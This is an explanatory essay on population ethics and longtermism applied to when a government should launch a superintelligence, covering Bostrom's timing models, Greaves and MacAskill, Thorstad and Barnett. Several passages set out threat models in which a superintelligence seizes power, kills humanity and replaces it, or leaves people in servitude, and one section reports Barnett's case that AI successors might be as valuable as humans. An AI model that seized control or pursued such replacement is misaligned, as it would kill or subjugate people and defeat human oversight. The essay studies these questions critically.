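Most people believe that it is wrong to knowingly create a child whose life will be nothing but misery, but that nobody has a duty to create a happy one. Jeff McMahan named this pair of beliefs the asymmetry.

The difference is hard to explain. If a child's future suffering is a reason against creating him, a child's future happiness seems to be a reason in favour. One explanation is that a miserable child can complain, while a happy child who never exists cannot. Parfit agrees that this has some force. But he says that happy children would have reason to be grateful for their lives, so this shows at most that avoiding complaints matters more than earning gratitude.

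Roberts defends the asymmetry differently. She accepts that a happy child loses something by never existing, but holds that a loss matters morally only if the person exists in the future where it occurs. A miserable child's loss therefore counts because the child exists to suffer it, while the loss of a happy child who is never born doesn't. This makes the two beliefs consistent, though someone who doubts the asymmetry may see no independent reason to accept Roberts's condition.

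Surprisingly, the asymmetry implies that it would be better if people stopped having children. Suppose 100 billion people will live in the future and 1% of them will have lives so bad that it would have been better if they had never been born. If bad lives count and good ones do not, the good lives cannot outweigh the billion bad ones.

Elliott Thornley, in *A Fission Problem for Person-Affecting Views*, sorts person-affecting views by how far they soften this result. On a "very hard" view, nobody may create happy people if that means also creating a single miserable one. On a "hard" view, enough happy lives can make up for the miserable ones but can never justify harming people who already count. On a "soft" view, happy lives can justify even that harm, but nobody is ever obliged to create them. An adviser with a soft view could tell a government that it may ask today's citizens to wait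 for the sake of future people but doesn't have to.

Some people might drop the asymmetry and ignore the welfare of these extra people, whether good or bad. Thornley replies that it would then be wrong to impose even a small burden on existing people to prevent a vast number of awful lives. Hard views also have strange results when all the future lives are good. If one person had to scratch her finger to ensure that any future generations existed, and everyone alive would have a wonderful life either way, then on a hard view, it would be wrong for her to scratch it.

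### The repugnant conclusion

The total view avoids these problems but has a serious problem of its own, which Parfit called the repugnant conclusion. It implies that for any population with excellent lives, some much larger population with lives barely worth living would be better. In one of Parfit's examples, a million people could live at welfare level 1,000, or 100 billion people could live at level 1, where life is barely worth living. On the total view, the larger population is better because its total welfare is 100 billion, compared with 1 billion for the smaller one.

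Philosophers have tried to change how welfare adds up, for example by ranking populations by average welfare. Suppose 1,000 people live at level 100. Adding one person in misery, at level −10, hardly lowers the average, but adding 1,000 people at level 50 lowers it to 75. Ranking by average welfare therefore implies that it is better to add the miserable person than the thousand people with good lives, which philosophers call the sadistic conclusion.

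Another method is to subtract a fixed amount for each person, so that a life adds value only if it is above a critical level. This also leads to the sadistic conclusion. If the critical level is 10, adding 1,000 people at level 5 counts as a loss of 5,000, while adding ten people in agony at level −100 counts as a loss of only 1,100. A weaker repugnant conclusion remains, since a huge population just above the critical level can count as better than a small one with excellent lives. Parfit (2016) thought this would be much less repugnant if, as John Broome supposes, lives at that level are reasonably good. But raising the level makes the sadistic conclusion worse.

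In a third group of theories, an extra person adds less value when the population is already large. Spears and Stefánsson (2021), in *Calibrating variable-value population ethics*, found that, under modest assumptions about the size and welfare of the world's population over time, these theories have implications that should trouble anyone who rejects the total view as repugnant.

Parfit can resist the repugnant conclusion with his two-part principle. The larger population gets 100 times as much in total, but each person gets a thousandth as much, and he thinks this smaller share matters more. He admits that someone could still build a more complicated argument for the conclusion from the claim that a larger total is always in one way better.

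No theory is likely to escape every objection. Budolfson and Spears (2022), in *Does the Repugnant Conclusion Have Important Implications for Axiology*, point to formal proofs that anyone who avoids the repugnant conclusion must give up some other principle. Arrhenius and Andersson (2022), in *The Repugnant Conclusion*, add that the problem affects any theory on which welfare matters when other things are equal, not only utilitarianism. Some philosophers, including Torbjörn Tännsjö and Michael Huemer, therefore accept the conclusion and argue that the repugnance comes from bias, perhaps including people's difficulty in grasping very large numbers.

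Rejecting the total view would not be enough to show that Ruth is right. Someone who ranks populations by average wellbeing, or who subtracts a critical level from each person's wellbeing before adding it up, still counts people whose existence depends on the choice, and would usually regret the loss of a long future full of good lives. The repugnant conclusion is a stronger objection to sacrificing quality of life for a larger population than to preventing extinction.

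Person-affecting views may not avoid the repugnant conclusion either. Thornley imagines a surgeon who can split Anna's brain and put each half into a copy of her body, so that two people continue her mental life. If the resulting people do not count because they are new, a person-affecting view can imply that the surgeon should not split Anna, even when both people would have wonderful lives and the split seems good for her. If they do count, the view can imply that everyone should be split into a vast number of people whose lives are barely worth living. Defenders could reply that we should not simply add up the welfare of Anna's successors. Philosophers have usually treated such cases as fantasy, but a digital mind that can copy itself would raise the same question.

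### Thirty years of births

In debates about AI, people sometimes use "person-affecting" to mean that only people alive now count. The difference between the two ideas is clear when a delay is long. Suppose a government considers waiting thirty years. At 130 million births a year, roughly the present rate, 3.9 billion babies would be born in that time. If 62 million people die each year, about four in ten of those alive at the end will be people whom Ruth's calculation leaves out today.

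About 100 million of these 3.9 billion future people are already in the womb. Barring an immediate catastrophe, they will be born whether the government launches or waits, so necessitarians count them. The present-people view excludes them if a person begins to exist at birth. Most of the other 3.8 billion are harder to classify. Couples will have children on either plan, but an early launch would soon change when they conceive, and so which children they have.

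Some person-affecting views count most of these children anyway. Thornley describes views that pair people across two outcomes even when they are different individuals, so that Clare's two possible children count as one child who could live to 40 or to 80. Similar numbers of children would be born during the thirty years on either plan, so almost all of them can be paired. A view with pairing therefore counts about 11.9 billion people, compared with 8 billion on the present-people view and about 8.1 billion on strict necessitarianism.

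The pairing works only if humanity survives on both plans. If an early launch led to a permanent dictatorship, the 3.9 billion children would be born into it, and a view that uses pairing would count their loss of freedom. If the launch killed everyone, no children would be born, so there would be nobody to pair. Person-affecting views can therefore disagree sharply about a dictatorship and still agree that the main loss in extinction is the death of people already alive.

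Ruth's view also changes with time. If the government waited thirty years before asking her again, she would fully count the people born in the meantime, because they would be alive. She can foresee this today. She could either recalculate each year or decide now to count everyone who will be alive at the launch.

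## The argument that future generations outweigh the present

Imran, the adviser who counts future people equally, assumed that 100 billion of them would live if humanity survived, which is a modest figure. If ten billion people lived on Earth in each century for another million years, the total would be 100 trillion. Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* (2003), in which he considers what follows if people also settle other stars, is an early argument for what philosophers now call longtermism, the view that improving the very long-term future is a key moral priority.

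### Bostrom's argument for safety over speed

The Virgo Supercluster, the cluster of galaxies that includes our own, contains roughly ten trillion stars. If ten billion people could live around an average star, the supercluster could hold 10²³ people at once (a 1 followed by 23 zeros). Each second of delay in settling it would then mean more than ten trillion fewer lives. Bostrom's figure is much higher if computers can run human minds. He estimates that a computer powered by one star could perform 10⁴² operations a second and that running a human mind takes about 10¹⁷, so the supercluster could support 10³⁸ minds. He says the exact numbers matter less than the fact that they are huge.

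Numbers like these seem to call for haste, but Bostrom reaches the opposite conclusion:

1. Advanced technology could allow an enormous number of people to live worthwhile lives across the reachable universe, for billions of years.
2. An outcome is better the more worthwhile lives it contains, whenever people live them.
3. A delay in settling space loses the lives that people would have lived there during the delay.
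4. An existential catastrophe loses nearly all the lives that would have followed.
5. People today can realistically change the date of settlement by years or decades, which is a tiny fraction of billions of years.
6. Even a small cut in existential risk therefore saves more lives, in expectation, than any realistic gain in speed.
7. Someone who wants the future to contain as many worthwhile lives as possible should put safety before speed.

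Bostrom says that cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years. If a space-faring civilisation lasted a billion years at a steady size, 10 million years would contain 1% of its lives. Imran's ten-year wait lowers the risk from 5% to 3%. With a future that long, the same reduction would still be worth a wait of 20 million years.

Premise 2 is the total view, so it has all of that view's difficulties. Bostrom replies that a weaker premise is enough. The conclusion still follows for someone who also values friendship, noble character or diversity, if a significant part of what she values grows with the number of good lives.

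Bostrom drew a different conclusion for a utilitarian with a person-affecting view, who in practice is concerned with people alive today. If none of them will live to see space settled, extinction would cut about 40 years from each of their lives. That would be a disaster on the scale of world poverty or disease, so preventing it would be very important but would not override everything else. But Bostrom thought it overconfident to put the chance of living long enough to see this below 1%, since medicine might learn to stop ageing. Even a small chance of living for billions of years could be worth more than an ordinary lifespan, provided that extra years and greater mental powers go on making life better. He was not sure they would, and remarked that Bill Gates does not seem dramatically better off than many people of modest means.

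If they do, people alive today could miss this future because a catastrophe kills them or because they die of old age first. Bostrom concluded that someone with Ruth's view has to balance the two dangers, while someone with Imran's should always choose safety.

### Strong longtermism

Greaves and MacAskill (2021) generalize this reasoning in *The case for strong longtermism*. They claim that in the most important decisions people face today, every option that is close to the best overall is also close to the best for the far future, and does much more good there than in the near future. They define the far future as starting about 100 years from now, and judge options by what people can know when they choose.

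Their main example is a society deciding how to spend money. They compare the number of future lives that $100 would save by reducing the risk of a catastrophe with the number of lives it would save by buying mosquito nets. Nets save a life from malaria for about $4,000, so $100 saves 0.025 lives. Their main estimate of the number of future beings is 10²⁴, and they also try 10¹⁸. Their most restricted estimate, 10¹⁴, assumes that humanity stays on Earth for about a million years and never creates digital minds.

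For AI, they start from a 0.1% chance of a catastrophe this century at least as bad as extinction, an estimate they consider very cautious. They suppose that $1 billion of well-targeted spending would prevent 1% of such catastrophes, lowering the risk by one in 100,000. Each $100 then lowers it by one in a trillion.

| Use of $100 | Lives saved if 10²⁴ are to come | If 10¹⁸ | If 10¹⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|
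| Finding the remaining large asteroids | 300,000 | 0.3 | 0.00003 |
| Strengthening health systems against pandemics | 200 million | 200 | 0.02 |
| Making advanced AI safer | 1 trillion | 1 million | 100 |
| Mosquito nets (near-term lives only) | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 |

On the restricted estimate, only AI safety does better than nets. Greaves and MacAskill acknowledge that it also has the least evidence behind it. They rely on expert judgement and their own guesses, whereas astronomers have counted asteroids. The figures also date from a time when the one major foundation focused on AI risk spent under $30 million a year on it, and an extra $100 is likely to achieve less as others spend more.

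The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that a catastrophe of this kind is likely. A common reason for expecting one is that power helps with almost any goal, so AI systems with many different goals would seek it. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) replies that money also helps with most goals, yet he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he cares about other things. An argument that AI threatens humanity would have to show that the AI's other concerns would be too weak to hold it back. He asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research, and it refused on moral grounds. A chatbot's answer is weak evidence of how a far more capable system would act, but Thorstad is right that the usefulness of power does not by itself show that an AI would take it at any cost.

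Even on the restricted estimate, AI safety comes out 4,000 times better than nets. To reverse that comparison, a sceptic would have to believe that the risk, or the share of it that spending can remove, is thousands of times smaller than the estimate assumes.

### Whether anyone can predict effects so far ahead

Matthew Barnett, who argues for developing AI faster, thinks nobody should base AI policy on effects over billions of years. Even housing policy experts, who have plenty of data, disagree about what a reform will do in twenty years. Nobody would start a devastating war because of a calculation that it would benefit people a billion years from now. Barnett concludes that governments should judge AI policy as they judge other policies, by the consequences they can foresee with some reliability.

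Greaves and MacAskill agree that the effects of most choices become impossible to foresee. A shopping trip may change who is born centuries later, but nobody can tell whether for better or worse, so those effects cancel out in an expected-value calculation. They think some choices are different because the world may soon enter what they call a persistent state, which lasts for an extremely long time once it begins. Extinction is the clearest example. Anyone who knows that humanity will not evolve a second time can see that preventing extinction would still matter in a million years, without forecasting what people will be doing then.

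Their other example is control of the world by a superintelligence, whether it seized power or a dictator gave it power to preserve his ideology. It could copy itself, watch everyone and never die, so its goals might shape society for as long as civilisation lasted. A large population would exist whether those goals were good or bad. Someone who rejects the total view could therefore still care which goals it had, provided she compares the lives of different people in the two futures.

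There is some support for Barnett's caution in a historical example. Greaves and MacAskill imagine medieval people who wanted to improve the far future. They would not have thought of speeding up the scientific revolution and might have spread Christianity by force instead. People today may be overlooking something equally important. Greaves and MacAskill answer that a person can only act on the possibilities she knows about, while allowing in her estimates for those she has missed. This is a good defence of the person who makes the decision, but it is less reassuring for the people who would be harmed if she were wrong. With a long delay to AI, that could be hundreds of millions of people.

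### Tiny chances of enormous value

Suppose a donor can either save a thousand people for certain or take a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving a quintillion (10¹⁸). The gamble saves a million people in expectation, a thousand times as many as the certain option, but it will almost certainly save no one, and the thousand will die. Many people think a theory that requires taking the gamble is wrong, and philosophers call such theories fanatical. Greaves and MacAskill regard this as one of the most plausible ways their argument could fail.

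They reply that the alternative may be worse, and cite an argument by Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas. Someone with a certain benefit is repeatedly offered a gamble with a slightly lower chance of winning a vastly larger prize. Each exchange looks worth making. If each one lowers the chance by 1%, about 2,750 exchanges bring it down to one in a trillion. Someone who prefers the original certainty to the last gamble must therefore refuse one of the exchanges, and so let a 1% fall in the chance of winning outweigh the larger prize, however large it is.

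Their second reply is that the chances are not so small for a whole society. People wear cycle helmets to avoid risks of about one in a million, and in the AI example $1 billion lowers the risk of catastrophe by one in 100,000. An individual who gives $10,000 lowers it by one in ten billion, so fanaticism is a more serious worry for her than for a government.

In Imran's case the change in risk is two percentage points, which is too large to ignore. But the estimate of how many people will live in the future can still depend on small probabilities. The estimate of 10¹⁸ lives, for example, corresponds to a one-in-a-billion chance that humanity fills the solar system. Imran can leave such possibilities out and use the restricted estimate of 10¹⁴. Waiting ten years would then save 2 trillion future lives and lose 422 million present ones, so he would give the same advice.

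### What happens if the danger never ends

Surviving one danger is worth less if another is likely to kill everyone soon afterwards. In *High risk, low reward* (2023), Thorstad shows how much this matters using a model from the philosopher Toby Ord. In the model, every century of human life has the same value, *v*, and the same chance of extinction, *r*. The expected value of the future is then *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*, which comes to only four centuries' worth of value if *r* is 20%, but 999 centuries' worth if *r* is 0.1%.

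In this model, halving the risk for the present century is worth half a century, however high the risk is. Cutting it from 20% to 10% makes survival 10 percentage points more likely, and survival is worth five centuries, counting the present one. Cutting it from 2% to 1% makes survival only one point more likely, but with a starting risk of 2%, survival is worth 50 centuries. Removing this century's risk completely would be worth just one century.

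If the risk is 20% in every century, reducing this century's risk by one percentage point is worth about five years of humanity's existence at today's value, far less than the 10 million years that Bostrom suggested. The reduction is worth more if later centuries are better or more populous. But even if a century's value grows with the square of the number of centuries from now, cutting this century's risk from 20% to 18% is worth only 4.5 times the value of the present century.

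Thorstad argues mainly against people who think both that today's risk is high and that reducing it has astronomical value. They can hold both views if they think humanity is in a "time of perils", in which risk is high now but will soon fall and stay low. The table gives his figures for cutting this century's risk by a tenth, if it starts at 20%.

| Risk per century after the perils end | Perils last 2 centuries | Perils last 20 centuries |
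|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 centuries | 0.1 centuries |
| 0.1% | 16 centuries | 0.4 centuries |
| 0.01% | 160 centuries | 3 centuries |

He compares the short period of danger to a weekend in which someone has a 20% chance of dying each day. It makes sense for her to spend a great deal to survive it. If the danger lasted all year, she would almost certainly die whatever she did, and would do better to enjoy the time she had.

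*High risk, low reward* examines several reasons to expect the danger to pass. People may become wiser, but Thorstad finds that nobody has explained how this would cut the risk as far and as fast as the argument requires. Richer societies may spend more on safety, as they do on the environment, but new safety technology can be dangerous too, since a device that steers asteroids away from Earth could also steer one towards it. Colonies on other planets would protect humanity from asteroids, but probably not from a hostile superintelligence or an engineered disease, at least in the next few centuries.

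Thorstad sets aside the possibility that advanced AI might end the period of danger by controlling the other risks. This is a large omission for anyone deciding when to launch a superintelligence, because a successful launch might make it possible to prevent later catastrophes but might also give people new ways to cause them.

A longtermist can also reply that she need not be confident the danger will pass. Greaves and MacAskill point out that a 50% chance of there being no future people only halves the expected number, while a 1% chance of a much larger population can multiply it by 100. The same reasoning applies to risk. If there is a 1% chance that risk will fall to one in a million per century after two dangerous centuries, that chance alone makes Thorstad's 10% cut worth about 160 centuries. This is still far less than Bostrom's figures imply, but more than enough to justify a delay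 of some years.

### Whether living people become a rounding error

If 10¹⁴ people are still to come, the 8 billion alive today are less than 0.01% of everyone whose welfare is at stake. A policy that killed half of the people alive today would save more lives than it took if the survivors recovered and it lowered the risk of extinction by 0.01 percentage points, because that reduction would save 10 billion lives in expectation. The blog essay *against longtermism* (2020) objects that Greaves and MacAskill, in an earlier version of their paper, tell people simply to ignore the next 100 to 1,000 years.

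Greaves and MacAskill reply that their claim is comparative. They think the available benefits for the far future are many times larger than the benefits of saving people now, not that the benefits of saving people now are small. They also distinguish what would be best from what people ought to do, since some acts, such as torture, may be wrong whatever good they achieve. They deny that their view would justify the guillotine even if the French Revolution had good effects in the long run, partly because France could have become a democracy without the Terror.

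They still think that people ought to give priority to the far future when a great deal is at stake, no serious moral prohibition applies and the personal sacrifice is fairly minor. This is plausible for someone choosing a charity or a career, but much less clear for a government that delays a superintelligence. In Ruth and Imran's example, waiting ten years leads to 600 million deaths, which nobody would call a minor sacrifice. A government that withholds a cure does not kill anyone in the way the guillotine did, but the sick could reasonably say that it had sacrificed them. Imran therefore needs a further argument to get from "waiting would be best" to "the government ought to wait".

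Mogensen, in *Staking Our Future*, rejects the idea that people's special duties and freedoms count for little whenever the stakes are high enough. He also uses the non-identity problem to argue that even if the best options are those that do most for the far future, it may not follow that people ought to choose them, at least for the kinds of improvement that Greaves and MacAskill focus on. Greaves and MacAskill answer that governments clearly ought to fight climate change, although most of its victims are not yet born and climate policy will affect who they will be.

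Others object to adding up small benefits. Each future person gains only a tiny chance of existing from a slightly safer launch, while someone dying now may lose everything. The philosopher Karri Heikkinen argues that the priority of the far future depends heavily on whether such benefits add up across people. Greaves and MacAskill give the example of a Briton deciding whether to fight in the Second World War. His service would make almost no difference to any one person, yet he may have had a duty to serve. They concede that serving did not mean giving up a chance to save many identified people. Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley object on more practical grounds that strict longtermism would demand more of citizens than a democratic government could ask.

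### If AI took humanity's place

Barnett also raises an objection that applies only to AI. An asteroid that killed everyone might leave no intelligent life on Earth to settle the stars. An AI system capable of destroying humanity would probably survive the catastrophe. It could then build a civilisation that spread through space, with as many inhabitants as Bostrom imagined for humanity. If those inhabitants had moral standing, most of the value of the future would remain, and the loss would fall mainly on the 8 billion people the AI had killed.

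Barnett calls this a terrible outcome, but says governments should weigh it against the lives that faster medical progress could save. He suspects that many people who favour delay care about the human species as such. A utilitarian who counts all sentient beings equally has no reason to share that preference. He argues that every generation dies and leaves the world to others, and that replacement by AI may not be much worse in this respect.

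Bostrom's definition of existential risk covers a permanent and drastic loss of potential as well as extinction. Under this definition, an AI civilisation would be an existential catastrophe if it were much worse than the one it replaced.

How much worse than a human civilisation an AI one would have to be to justify waiting depends on the size of the future. Suppose that 10¹⁴ people would live if humanity survived, and that Imran's ten-year wait again lowers the risk of extinction by two percentage points. If nothing replaced humanity, waiting would save 2 trillion future lives. If an AI civilisation replaced it and was 90% as valuable, waiting would save the equivalent of 200 billion, far more than the 422 million lives lost among people alive today. Imran would change his advice only if the AI civilisation were at least 99.98% as valuable as a human one. With his original figure of 100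 billion future people, that threshold falls to 79%.

Barnett's argument therefore has to show that, in a very large future, AI successors would be worth almost exactly as much as humans, or more. He thinks they could well be worth more, since nobody has good evidence either way. A 10% chance that they would be twice as valuable as humans would offset a 10% chance that they would be worthless, and the choice would then depend on the effects on present people.

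The case for delay is easiest to make if the AI systems might not be conscious. A universe full of machines that felt nothing would contain no welfare, so the loss would be as complete as after an asteroid strike. Barnett answers that many leading theories of consciousness allow for conscious AI. But those theories still leave room for doubt, and when the future at stake is very large, even modest doubt is enough to favour waiting, unless an equal chance of a better outcome offsets it.

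The AI systems might also be conscious and have worthless or cruel aims. A superintelligence that wanted only to produce as many paperclips as possible might still create a vast workforce of conscious AIs and not care whether they suffered. Barnett expects real systems to be less alien than this, because developers train them on human writing. But the argument concerns only systems that would kill or overpower humanity, and a system that had killed 8 billion people to get what it wanted would have shown little concern for the welfare of others. This is some evidence that its civilisation would be worse than ours, though the descendants of violent conquerors have sometimes built decent societies.

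People might also want humanity to continue no matter what would replace it, and a theory that counts people's wishes has to include this one. Barnett doubts that the wish is very strong. He imagines a choice between two futures. In the first, everyone alive gets a hundred years of utopia and then dies painlessly, and sentient aliens take over the world. In the second, everyone alive gets two years of misery and then dies painfully, and a new population of humans replaces them. He suspects that most people would choose the first. They probably would, but someone could choose it and still think that the end of humanity was a serious loss.

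The most direct answer to Barnett's point about prediction is that AI might make a bad future permanent. If the first superintelligence keeps its goals forever, a few years of safety research before its launch could have a permanent effect. Barnett replies that human goals could also become permanent. A delay that kept people in control might preserve their prejudices, when AI successors would have done better. He also says that policy shouldn't rest on a slightly better than even chance that delay is good, because the next piece of evidence could reverse that estimate.

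He asks supporters of delay to show that it would make the future permanently better rather than just postpone the same transfer of power to AI. That depends on what people would do with the time. If researchers learned how to give a superintelligence decent goals, the delay could improve everything that came after it. If they learned nothing, the same system would take over ten years later, and waiting would mainly affect people already alive. Some of them would gain ten more years, while others would die before a cure arrived.

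## How long to delay if only people alive now count

A delay that did nothing for later generations would still matter to people alive today. To work out how long they should be willing to wait, Bostrom sets aside future people and digital minds and looks for the launch date that gives people now living the longest expected lives. In reply to readers, he says he would not endorse this view all things considered, but thinks it could be part of a more plausible one.

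### Launching now or never

In his launch-or-never comparison, Bostrom gets the threshold of about 97% by comparing 40 more years of ordinary life with 1,400 years after a successful launch. The 40 years is roughly world life expectancy at birth (about 73) minus the median age (a little over 30). The 1,400 years follows from a constant death rate of about 0.07% a year.

If people would live another *L* years after a successful launch, the highest acceptable risk is 1 − 40/*L*. This threshold is 33% if they would live another 60 years, 60% for 100 years and 90% for 400. The answer therefore depends heavily on whether a superintelligence could stop ageing. If it could, the difference between 400 years and 1,400 hardly matters. If it only cured some diseases, a launch with a 40% risk might shorten the average life. The threshold also rises if the quality of life improves. If life after the launch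 were twice as good as life now, the 33% would become 67%.

Most people would refuse a coin toss that either doubled their remaining life or killed them immediately. Bostrom accounts for this by giving extra years less weight the more years someone already has. If that weight falls at a rate typical in health economics, 1,400 more years of life are only about 14 times as good as 40, though they are 35 times as long. Someone with these preferences would refuse the coin toss but would still accept a risk of death of up to about 93% for a chance at the 1,400 years.

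One reader objected that the same reasoning would have justified earlier generations in gambling everything on a slim chance of immortality. Suppose people in 1800 had been offered a 5% chance of living for 1,400 years and a 95% chance of extinction. Bostrom's simple comparison favours the gamble, since 5% of 1,400 is 70 years. If they had taken it, they would probably have died and nobody born since would have existed. This is mainly an objection to counting only present people, and Bostrom partly concedes it when he replies that counting only present people is just one part of ethics.

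Another reader pointed out that a failed launch might leave people alive in permanent servitude, an outcome that Bostrom's models omit because they include only long life and death. If life in servitude were as bad as the hoped-for life would be good, each percentage point of this risk would count as much as two points of extinction risk. On the other hand, Bostrom notes that a misaligned superintelligence might not kill everyone.

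### When waiting makes a launch safer

A government can also launch later, after more safety research. Bostrom's timing model needs four quantities:

- *m*₀ is the yearly death rate before launch, 1/40 or 2.5%.
- *m*₁ is the yearly death rate after a successful launch, 1/1,400 or about 0.07%.
- *p*₀ is the probability that a launch today would kill everyone.
- *r* is the continuous rate at which safety work lowers that probability. A fall of 10% a year corresponds to an *r* of 0.105.

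After a wait of *t* years, the share of people still alive is *S* = e^(−*m*₀*t*) and the launch risk is *p* = *p*₀e^(−*rt*). The average person's expected remaining life is then

*E* = (1 − *S*)/*m*₀ + *S*(1 − *p*)/*m*₁.

The first term is the time people live before the launch. The second is the chance of surviving both the wait and the launch, multiplied by the 1,400 years that follow.

To find the best date, consider waiting slightly longer, with all changes expressed as yearly rates. Safety work lowers the launch risk by *rp*. People also get some more ordinary life, which is worth *m*₁ when 1,400 years count as 1. But a share *m*₀ of them die first, and this costs them the long life if the launch would have succeeded, which has probability 1 − *p*. Waiting is worthwhile as long as *rp* + *m*₁ is greater than *m*₀(1 − *p*). The two sides are equal when

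*p* = (*m*₀ − *m*₁)/(*m*₀ + *r*).

The government should launch once the risk has fallen to this level. The wait is therefore

*t* = (1/*r*) ln[*p*₀(*m*₀ + *r*)/(*m*₀ − *m*₁)],

or zero if the formula gives a negative number.

Suppose a launch today carries a 20% risk and the risk falls by 10% a year. The rule is to launch when the risk reaches 18.6%, which takes about 8 months. Launching at once gives an expected 1,120 years of life, and waiting 8 months adds only about 10 months to that. Waiting five years gives about 26 fewer years than launching on the best date, a loss of some 2%. So although the formula gives a precise date, missing it by a few years makes little difference.

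The table gives the best delay for other starting risks, using Bostrom's results.

| Yearly fall in risk | Launch when risk reaches | Starting risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | None | None | None | 14.3 years | 35.5 years |
| 10% | 19% | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.9 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.9 years |
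| 90% | 1.0% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |

A long wait is unnecessary when safety work progresses very fast, and often pointless when it progresses very slowly. The longest waits come when the starting risk is very high and progress is slow but still worth waiting for. In the first row, where safety work removes only 1% of the risk each year, the best policy if only present people count is to launch with a 69% chance of killing everyone.

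The assumption that people would live another 1,400 years affects these short delays even more than it affects the 97% threshold. In the example with a 20% risk, the best delay rises from 8 months to about 5 years if people would live another 100 years after a successful launch, and to nearly 11 years if they would live another 60. Someone who expects steady but modest medical progress after a launch should therefore favor a much longer delay than Bostrom's main results suggest.

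### The same choice when all future people count

Imran, who counts everyone who might ever live, cares mainly about whether humanity survives. Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021) gives a way to calculate the launch date that best serves this aim. It weighs the one-off danger of launching against the background risk, *h*, that something else destroys humanity in each year of waiting.

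The probability that humanity survives both the wait and the launch is e^(−*ht*)(1 − *p*). Waiting longer lowers the launch risk at a rate of *rp*, but it reduces the chance of survival at a rate of *h*(1 − *p*) because another catastrophe might come first. The best time to launch is when these rates are equal, at *p* = *h*/(*h* + *r*).

This is Bostrom's rule with humanity's death rate in place of a person's. If the background risk is 0.1% a year and the launch risk falls by 10% a year, as in Binder's example, the government should launch when the launch risk is just under 1%. Starting from 20%, the wait is about 29 years. If the background risk is 1% a year instead, the wait is about 8 years.

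The following illustrative comparison combines the two models. It uses Bostrom's death rates, a starting risk of 20% that falls by 10% a year, and a background risk of 0.1%.

| Delay | Risk at launch | Expected remaining years for a person alive now | Chance that humanity survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 1,120 | 80% |
| 8 months | 19% | 1,121 | 81% |
| 8 years | 9% | 1,055 | 91% |
| 29 years | 1% | 692 | 96% |

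Ruth, who counts only people alive now, would choose 8 months, and Imran would choose 29 years. But people alive now would lose less from a compromise than the gap suggests. Waiting 8 years instead of 8 months reduces their life expectancy by about 6% and raises humanity's chance of survival by ten percentage points. One of Bostrom's readers similarly calculated that if people would give up 10% of their life expectancy for the sake of future generations, the best delay in this example rises from 8 months to 11 years.

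Imran's rule assumes that humanity is safe once a launch succeeds, and that its future is so long that a few decades of delay would take away almost none of its value. If serious danger continued after the launch, as Thorstad thinks it might, survival would be worth less and the deaths during the wait would matter more.

The background risk is also very uncertain. It includes nuclear war and engineered pandemics, and it should include the chance that someone else launches a dangerous system while this government waits. A rival close to building one could make *h* much larger than 0.1%. If there were no background risk, Imran would wait for as long as safety kept improving, however slowly.

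### A check against the number of deaths

A simpler way to test a proposed delay is to count only deaths among people alive now. A year's delay would lead to at most about 62 million deaths, or 0.75% of the 8.3 billion people alive, while extinction would kill all of them. The delay therefore breaks even if it lowers the risk of extinction by 0.75 percentage points.

Barnett would accept a one-year delay that cut the risk by ten percentage points, but not a ten-year delay that cut it by one. The check supports both judgments. The one-year delay would save about 830 million lives in expectation and lose 62 million. The ten-year delay would save 83 million and lose about 620 million, so it would need to lower the risk by about 7.5 points to break even. Ruth's answers also fit that threshold, since she would wait ten years to lower the risk from 20% to 3%, but not from 5% to 3%.

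The check assumes that a superintelligence would prevent every death from the day of its launch. If it prevented half of them, a cut in extinction risk of about 0.4 percentage points per year of delay would be enough to justify waiting. The check also counts each death equally, although most people who die in an ordinary year are old and an extinction would kill people of every age. Equal counting is reasonable if everyone could otherwise have lived for centuries. If medicine would give an old person only a few more years, the check overstates the harm of waiting. It also assumes that delay makes AI safer, which Barnett doubts. He thinks technologies such as aircraft and anaesthesia became safer mainly because people used them widely and fixed the problems they found.

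Compared with this check, Bostrom's timing formula exaggerates how many people would die during a short delay. It assumes a constant death rate of 2.5%, which gives the right average remaining lifespan but implies about 200 million deaths in the first year, more than three times the actual number. The actual number is lower because most people alive today are young, and most of their deaths will come decades from now.

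The best launch date depends on the death rate at that date. Among people alive today, that rate will rise from 0.75% as they age. With a more realistic rate of about 1% at launch, the best choice in the main example is to wait until the risk falls to 8%, which takes almost nine years instead of 8 months. The increase is smaller when safety improves quickly. If the risk halves every year, the best delay rises from 2.6 years to a little over 4.

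This doesn't change Bostrom's broader finding that delays of less than ten years are often best for present people. It also brings the dates Ruth and Imran would choose closer together. With a background extinction risk of 1% a year, they would choose almost the same date, because humanity would be about as likely to die out in a given year as a living person would be to die. They disagree most when the annual risk of extinction is much lower than a living person's annual risk of death.

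### Swift to harbor, slow to berth

The calculations so far assume that a powerful system already exists and that safety improves at a steady rate. Bostrom's more detailed model drops both assumptions. In Phase 1, developers are still working towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do most intellectual work about as well as people can. In Phase 2, the system exists and developers can pause before they deploy it widely.

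Bostrom expects a "safety windfall" at the start of Phase 2, when safety work goes fastest because researchers can study the real system and use it to help them. In his model, the launch risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for 3.6 months, then at 25% for a year, then at 5% or 10% for five years, and at 2% after that. The risk falls by almost half in the first 1.3 years. At 5% a year, the next five years remove less than a quarter of what remains.

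This version also treats life after launch as twice as good, gives less value to extra years in a long life, and discounts later years by 3% a year. The table shows how long developers should pause once AGI exists, if safety improves by 5% a year both before AGI and in the five-year stage.

| Years until AGI exists | Risk of a launch today: 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.6 months | 1.3 years | 1.3 years | 6.3 years |
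| 5 | 3.6 months | 9.4 months | 1.3 years | 2.2 years |
| 10 | 1.2 months | 3.6 months | 1.3 years | 1.3 years |
| 20 | None | 3.6 months | 11.1 months | 1.3 years |

Several answers recur because each marks the point where a stage of faster progress ends. Bostrom chose the lengths and rates of these stages as plausible assumptions, and nobody has measured them. The table is good evidence for ending the delay when progress slows, but not for the figure of 1.3 years.

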